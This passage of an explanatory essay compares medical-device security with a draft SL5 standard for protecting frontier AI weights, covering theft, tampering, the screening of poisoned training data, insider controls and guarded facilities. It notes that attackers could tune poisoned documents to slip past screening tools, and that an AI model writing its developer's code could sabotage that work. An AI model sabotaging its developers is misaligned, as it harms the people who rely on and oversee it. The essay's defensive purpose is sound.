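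Thiergart and colleagues name integrity as one of the standard's three aims, along with confidentiality and availability, and they discuss attackers who poison data or sabotage research. But some of the strongest measures protect mainly against theft. For example, a physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop anyone from copying the weights out of an enclave, even if every other protection fails.

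Suppose a model has 500 billion weights that take up 1 terabyte, and outgoing data is limited to 1 megabit per second (an invented figure). Copying the whole model out would take about three months, which gives the company a good chance of noticing. An attacker who wants to change the model may need to send in only a megabyte, which would take eight seconds at the same speed, and the limit doesn't apply to incoming data.

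Other parts of the standard are more useful against tampering. The processors would accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, check the signature on every program before running it, and prove their identity to one another before exchanging data. They would also stop their host computer from reading or changing protected memory. This goes further than most device practice, because an intruder who controlled the host still could not directly edit the weights on the chip. Commercial chips don't yet meet the whole requirement. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell processors rely on the host's main processor for part of this protection.

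Even a perfect chip would run a signed training program that contained a malicious change. Training is supposed to change the weights, so the chip can't distinguish good changes to them from bad ones. The company still has to review the code before signing it and keep track of the data.

The standard requires a separate holding area for outside data. Automated tools screen everything that arrives, people review what the tools flag, and only data that passes can leave the holding area. The company also records which version of the screening tool checked which data, so it can recheck old data when the tool improves. A hospital does something similar when it keeps its SBOMs and searches them after someone announces a new flaw.

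Screening could help even if it misses some poisoned documents. An attacker who needs 250 of them to get through would have to plant 25,000 if a screening tool caught 99%. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues found for web comments, the attacker would have to comment on about 19 million pages instead of 190,000. This calculation assumes that the tool misses documents at random, but a capable attacker would write many versions, test them on similar tools and plant only the ones that passed. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available tools are not good enough against such attackers, and list the problem as an open question.

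A company also has to decide early whether to guard against sabotage as well as theft, because the draft's building rules depend on that choice. If it builds only to protect its weights and keys from theft and changes its mind in 2029, it may have to rebuild.

### Secret weights, insiders and guarded buildings

Medical device security offers little help with keeping weights secret, and AI developers can learn more about that from banks and intelligence agencies. Anyone who buys a patient monitor gets a copy of its software, and Claroty could read the Contec monitor's programs after removing a chip. A sensible manufacturer therefore designs products to stay safe even after an attacker has read the code. AI developers should try to do the same, but for them theft also makes later tampering easier.

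Insiders are a second gap. A device maker's quality system is good at catching employees' mistakes, but it depends on them keeping truthful records. The draft SL5 standard sorts staff into five levels of trust, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. It also requires two people for sensitive operations on the weights.

A rough calculation shows why that helps. Suppose 50 employees can change the weights, and each has a 1% chance of working for an attacker. The chance that at least one of them is working for an attacker is about 39%. If every change needs two people, the attacker needs two such employees, and the chance falls to about 9%. If the company also cuts the number with access to ten, it falls to about 0.4%. The true risk would be higher, because a state that had recruited one employee would try to recruit another, and because busy people approve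 things without reading them.

Private companies may also be unable to vet people well enough. They can't search government intelligence files, and employment and privacy laws limit what they may ask. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether level 5 is possible without the government's help. They also count AI models as possible insiders, since a model that writes code for its developer could sabotage the work. Their first draft has no measures designed specifically against such sabotage.

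The two fields differ most in physical defence. In the FDA's example of the open communication port, the manufacturer could treat the risk as controlled because an attacker would need to touch the device. That is reasonable for a pump, since someone standing beside the patient could do harm in simpler ways. It would be a poor assumption for a data centre that holds one of the world's most valuable models.

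The draft standard therefore borrows from the rules for rooms that hold US intelligence secrets. Staff would enter through two interlocking doors that admit one person at a time, and nobody could be alone inside. The walls would block radio signals, which can leak information from equipment, and wireless devices would be banned. Hospitals have nothing comparable, and patients, visitors and cleaners walk past the equipment all day. A hospital that runs an open model has no secret weights to protect, but it should still lock the server room, since a visitor with a USB stick could replace the model.
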